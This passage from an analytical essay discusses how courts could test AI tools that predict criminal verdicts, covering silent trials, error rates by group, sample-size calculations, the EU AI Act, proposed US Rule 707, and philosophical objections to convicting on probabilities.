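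Kapoor and colleagues favour narrower tools that check a document for a specific error. The US Social Security Administration has one that flags decisions denying benefits without addressing one of the applicant's medical claims. A person can check each flag by reading the claim and the decision, which contain everything relevant. A criminal version might flag convictions where the judgment never discusses an alibi the defence raised.

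When a tool is used to advise on a plea, its prediction can make itself come true. If the tool predicts conviction and the defendant pleads guilty as a result, the record shows a conviction and the tool appears to have been right. Medvedeva and McBride also point out that lawyers rarely give a plain "win or lose" answer. They warn clients that the court may not accept their account, or that the law may change. People without a lawyer have no one to add such warnings to a classifier's output, and Medvedeva and McBride consider it essential that any tool for them explain its predictions in legal terms.

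### Testing on the court's own cases

A court can collect the evidence in stages, so that a tool that fails early never affects a defendant.

The developers start by naming the user and the moment of use, and they restrict the input to documents that this user has at that moment. They also audit the input for outcome leakage. Medvedeva and McBride explain that for someone considering a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, the available documents are the person's own account or the rulings of national courts, usually in the national language. The Court's summaries of communicated cases come too late, since it writes them only after receiving the application. ADELE, a website that predicts Italian and Bulgarian VAT rulings, lets users type in their own claims, but according to Medvedeva and McBride, its developers neither trained nor evaluated it on such claims.

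Next, the developers fix the model's exact version, the prompt, the cut-off and the rule for declining to answer, and deposit a record of all four with the court. Any new version needs a new test, so if the model runs on a company's servers, the contract has to guarantee that the company won't replace it during the test. Google replaced its model between two of Fezzi's runs.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool makes a prediction for every new case that meets criteria fixed in advance. A third party stores each prediction with a time stamp before the verdict. The tool can't rely on hints from the verdict or memory of it, because the verdict doesn't exist yet. Neither the judge nor the parties see the prediction, so it can't be self-fulfilling. The fixed criteria and stored predictions also prevent the developers from quietly dropping cases the tool got wrong.

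Good results from other courts are not a substitute for results from the court's own cases. Kapoor and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in more than half of US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend if released before trial. Its developers used data from 1.5 million cases across the country, but the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was a tenth of the rate in those data. When so few defendants reoffend violently, far more of the tool's "high risk" labels will be wrong.

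The court also needs the error rates for each common charge and each large group of defendants. COMPAS, another tool for predicting reoffending, was right about 65% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a news organisation, which found that COMPAS had twice as many false positives for Black defendants as for White ones. For a legal-outcome classifier, the equivalent is a false guilty rate that differs between groups. A court can't infer the cause from the gap alone, because groups with different acquittal rates will usually have different error rates even if the tool's probabilities are equally well calibrated for both. But a court that has only the overall error rate won't know there is a gap to investigate. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a study in which people with no background in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did,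 so a comparison with predictions by untrained people is worth including.

### Letting the tool decline to answer

The developers can let the tool abstain when a case text doesn't settle the verdict. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 cases, a perfect classifier that abstains on the 400 unclear ones makes no mistakes.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier makes a prediction for 600 of the 1,000 defendants but for only 30 of the 130 who were acquitted. The defendants who most need an accurate tool usually get no prediction. A developer could also lower the false guilty rate by having the classifier abstain whenever a case looks at all like an acquittal. The court therefore needs separate abstention rates for acquitted and convicted defendants, as well as the error rates on the cases where the classifier makes a prediction.

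A judge could also infer something about the likely verdict from the tool's abstentions. In this example, courts acquitted 25% of the defendants for whom the tool gave no answer and 5% of the rest.

### How many acquittals the test needs

Suppose the court wants to be 95% confident that the false guilty rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of getting n acquittals right in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The test needs enough acquittals to make that chance 5% or less:

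0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The tool therefore has to get 59 out of 59 acquittals right. At an acquittal rate of 5%, that takes about 1,180 defendants. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 acquittals, or about 5,980 defendants.

These are minimum numbers, and a good tool will often fail such a strict test by bad luck. A tool with a true false guilty rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 right. The court can allow a few errors if it collects more acquittals:

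| Errors allowed | Acquittals needed for a 5% limit | Defendants, at a 5% acquittal rate | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 55% |
| 6 | 234 | 4,680 | 81% |

The evaluators have to choose a row before the test begins. If they start with the first row and move to the second after an error, the tool gets two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

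The number of acquittals also varies by chance. A sample of 1,180 defendants will contain fewer than 59 acquittals about half the time. Evaluators can plan for about 1,450 defendants, which gives a 95% chance of at least 59 acquittals, or they can keep adding defendants until they reach the 59th acquittal. These numbers assume that the cases are independent, so the sample needs to be larger if it includes trials with several defendants.

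Separate guarantees for separate groups require many more acquittals. If the court wants the 5% limit for each of four charges, it needs 59 acquittals for each, or 236 in all. To be 95% confident about all four at once, it needs about 86 for each. If one group makes up a tenth of all defendants and has the usual 5% acquittal rate, the court has to wait for about 11,800 defendants to get 59 acquittals from that group. Several courts could pool their cases to save time, but the tool might then do badly in one court without this showing in the pooled rate.

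A program that predicts acquittal for everyone would pass every version of this test, so the protocol also needs a limit on the false acquittal rate. This rate is easy to measure. If the tool is wrong about 20% of the roughly 1,120 convicted defendants in the smallest sample, the margin of error is only about 2.3 percentage points.

OBJECTION, the system that Jeong and Lee tested on real Korean acquittals, had a false guilty rate of 16.69%, far above the 5% limit. At that rate, the chance of getting 59 acquittals right in a row would be about 1 in 50,000. Nobody has given a current model this kind of test.

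### Whether judges decide better with the output

An accurate tool can still make a judge's decisions worse. For example, a panel of lawyers might agree that acquittal is the right verdict in each of 100 mock case files. Judges working without the tool acquit in 80 of them, and the tool predicts acquittal in 90. If their mistakes are independent, the judges and the tool disagree on 26 files, and the tool is right in 18 of those.

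The tool is more accurate than the judges, but whether it helps them depends on when they defer to it. Suppose judges who disagree with the tool defer to it half the time. They correct nine of their own mistakes and adopt four of the tool's, which brings them to 85 correct acquittals. If they defer only when the tool predicts conviction, perhaps because acquitting against its prediction feels risky, they correct none of their own mistakes, adopt four of the tool's, and end up with 76 correct acquittals.

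Only an experiment with judges can show which of these happens. Mock files are a sensible start, because they put no real defendant at risk and let the evaluators include files the tool gets wrong. The experiment should mainly measure how often judges follow the wrong predictions, separately for convictions and acquittals.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the PSA's assessment for a random selection of defendants before deciding on the conditions of their release. In the preliminary data, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. Weaker evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men it rated as risky.

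The trial covered one county and a decision about release, so we can't infer from it how judges would react to a forecast of their own verdict. It does show that a court can run such an experiment, and that giving a judge a risk score doesn't necessarily improve anything. It also suggests that an average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different groups.

An experiment to test whether seeing a classifier's output changes judges' verdicts would have to be large. If judges normally convict 95% of defendants and seeing the output lowers this to 93%, the evaluators need about 2,200 cases with the output and 2,200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more if a few judges decide most of the cases.

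Once judges see the predictions, the verdict also stops being an independent measure of the tool's accuracy. If judges start to follow the tool, its measured accuracy rises even when it is wrong. Evaluators then need another standard, such as a review of the files by lawyers who don't know what the tool predicted. For the same reason, a court that adopts a tool has to keep hiding the predictions from judges in a random share of cases, or it will lose the ability to measure the tool's errors.

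### The legal position in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats some legal-outcome classifiers as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk systems, includes those meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. This would normally cover a tool that predicts verdicts for a judge, but not a defence lawyer's own forecasting tool. The Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. Under the preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

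High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, applies these requirements to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date and lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

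The Act's requirements generally don't apply to a high-risk system that a provider puts into service before December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no number, so a court would still have to decide whether a false guilty rate of 5% is low enough.

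In the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires reliable methods when an expert witness relies on AI. The main federal proposal, Rule 707, would apply similar requirements when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. It covers evidence at trial, but not what judges may consult in chambers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that it would not advance the rule for now. It rewrote the draft and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn.

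The revised draft is still the closest thing to an official description of the evidence a court might want. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The note that accompanies it mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low rate of error. It would have judges consider whether:

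- the training data represent the population in the case
- somebody has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and the opposing party has access to it
- anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The note allows an exception if validation studies establish a low error rate and an expert describes how the system was trained. A silent trial in the same court would be a suitable validation study.

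Commentators disagreed about whether the rule is necessary. The committee reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association consider it timely because parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted to wait until a problem arose. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant.

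*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether proposed Rule 707 is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

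Guidance to judges is more general. Since January 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court's policy has allowed judges and lawyers to use AI if they comply with legal and ethical standards, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee that will develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI in the courts. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and does not recommend AI for legal analysis. None of these documents sets an error rate or a sample size.

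### Whether judges should use such a tool at all

None of these tests would satisfy Medvedeva and McBride. They agree with Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, two researchers on AI and law, that judges should not use outcome predictors, however good the predictions are. In their view, judges should not let such a system decide a case or use it to check a decision they are about to make against its prediction.

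One of their reasons is that judges must be independent and base their decisions on law. A prediction is information about what other judges did, which is not a legal reason to do the same. They also worry that judges who align their decisions with a model will lose skills, and that the law will stagnate, since a model can learn only from past decisions. The model would classify a new defence that no court has yet accepted as a losing argument.

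Explanations could answer part of this objection. Medvedeva and McBride want them to be grounded in law, to concern future judgments and to be suitably tested for soundness. In 2023 they knew of no system that met all three conditions. Language models have since become much better at writing legal arguments, but a well-written argument may not be the reason for the model's prediction.

Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. They oppose using predictors to decide cases or make final recommendations to a decision-maker, because the input often lacks relevant information and the results are hard to evaluate. They accept tools that find common errors in a lawyer's brief, as long as the lawyer can ignore the suggestions. If better evaluation became possible, it would remove part of their objection but would not affect Medvedeva and McBride's.

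The argument for decision support is that judges make mistakes too, and a system like Jeong and Lee's could point them to doubts they overlooked. In the war crimes appeal that *Judge AI* used, GPT-4o followed precedent, while the defendant's character swayed the judges. The paper started from the idea that models might be cheap and tireless adjudicators.

*Judge AI* draws only cautious conclusions from this. Law students who decided the same case also followed precedent more than the judges did and were less affected by sympathy, yet few people would conclude that students make better judges. A model's higher score doesn't resolve the old dispute in legal philosophy over whether a judge should ever depart from the rules to avoid an unjust result.

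The two sides disagree less about tools for finding overlooked innocence than about tools that output a probability of conviction. If a program flags a passage showing that the victim was still holding a knife, the judge can read it and decide whether it matters. The program's error rate then matters less, because the judge relies on the passage itself. If the program reports an 88% chance of conviction, the judge has nothing to look up and can only trust the number or ignore it.

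Pointing out passages to a judge also has risks. Jeong and Lee's lawyer agent made their system much more likely to acquit guilty defendants, and it might have a similar effect on a human judge. Defence lawyers could instead use the same program before trial and present what it finds. The prosecutor could then respond, and the judge would get no advice from a machine. Medvedeva and McBride's objection to use by judges doesn't apply to that arrangement.

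### Why a probability is not proof

A further objection is that even an exactly correct probability of guilt may not be enough to justify a conviction. In a thought experiment that goes back to the legal scholar Charles Nesson (1979), a group of prisoners kills a guard while one prisoner stands aside, and nobody can tell which one. If there were 100 prisoners in the yard, each would have a 99% probability of being guilty. Most people still think it would be wrong to convict one of them on that number alone, although courts convict on witness testimony that is probably less reliable.

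Philosophers have offered different explanations. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argues that proof has to be causally connected to what this defendant did. A witness's testimony is connected in this way because the witness saw the act, but the number of prisoners in the yard is not. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), instead point out that the 99% would have been the same if the defendant had been the one who stood aside.

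A classifier that predicts conviction because courts convict 95% of defendants has two defects. It bases its prediction on the outcomes of other people's cases, and it would make the same prediction for an innocent defendant. The false guilty rate measures something close to the second defect.

Thomson's account can explain how a DNA match differs from a classifier's output, even if, as one reply has it, all evidence is statistical in the end. A DNA match is persuasive only because few other people would match, and courts accept it. But the DNA sample from the scene is also a trace somebody left there, and no similar trace links a classifier's output to the crime.

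Another reply is that a good classifier uses the facts of the case as well as the base rate, and paired tests can show that it does. This answers the objection better than high accuracy does, but it raises a new problem, because the judge already has the facts in the text.

A judge who has read the case file and then treats a model's prediction from that file as new evidence counts the same facts twice. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of guilt after reading the file, which is odds of 9 to 1, and Model B from the earlier example then uses the same file to predict conviction. Model B predicts conviction for 90% of convicted defendants and 40% of acquitted ones, so its prediction seems to multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. That would make the judge about 95% sure, even though no new evidence has come in.

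The prediction could still be useful as a second opinion on the same file, since it might reveal a mistake. A judge who disagrees with it should reread the file. The judge should adjust the probability of guilt only if they know how often the tool is right in such disagreements, which a court would also have to measure.

The objection is much weaker when nobody is punished on the basis of the output. A review body does not need proof of innocence to open a file, and a 9% chance of finding an unsound conviction may be reason enough. A defence office can likewise assign an investigator because a case resembles earlier acquittals. Both decisions are about where to look for evidence, and any later acquittal would depend on what the investigators found.
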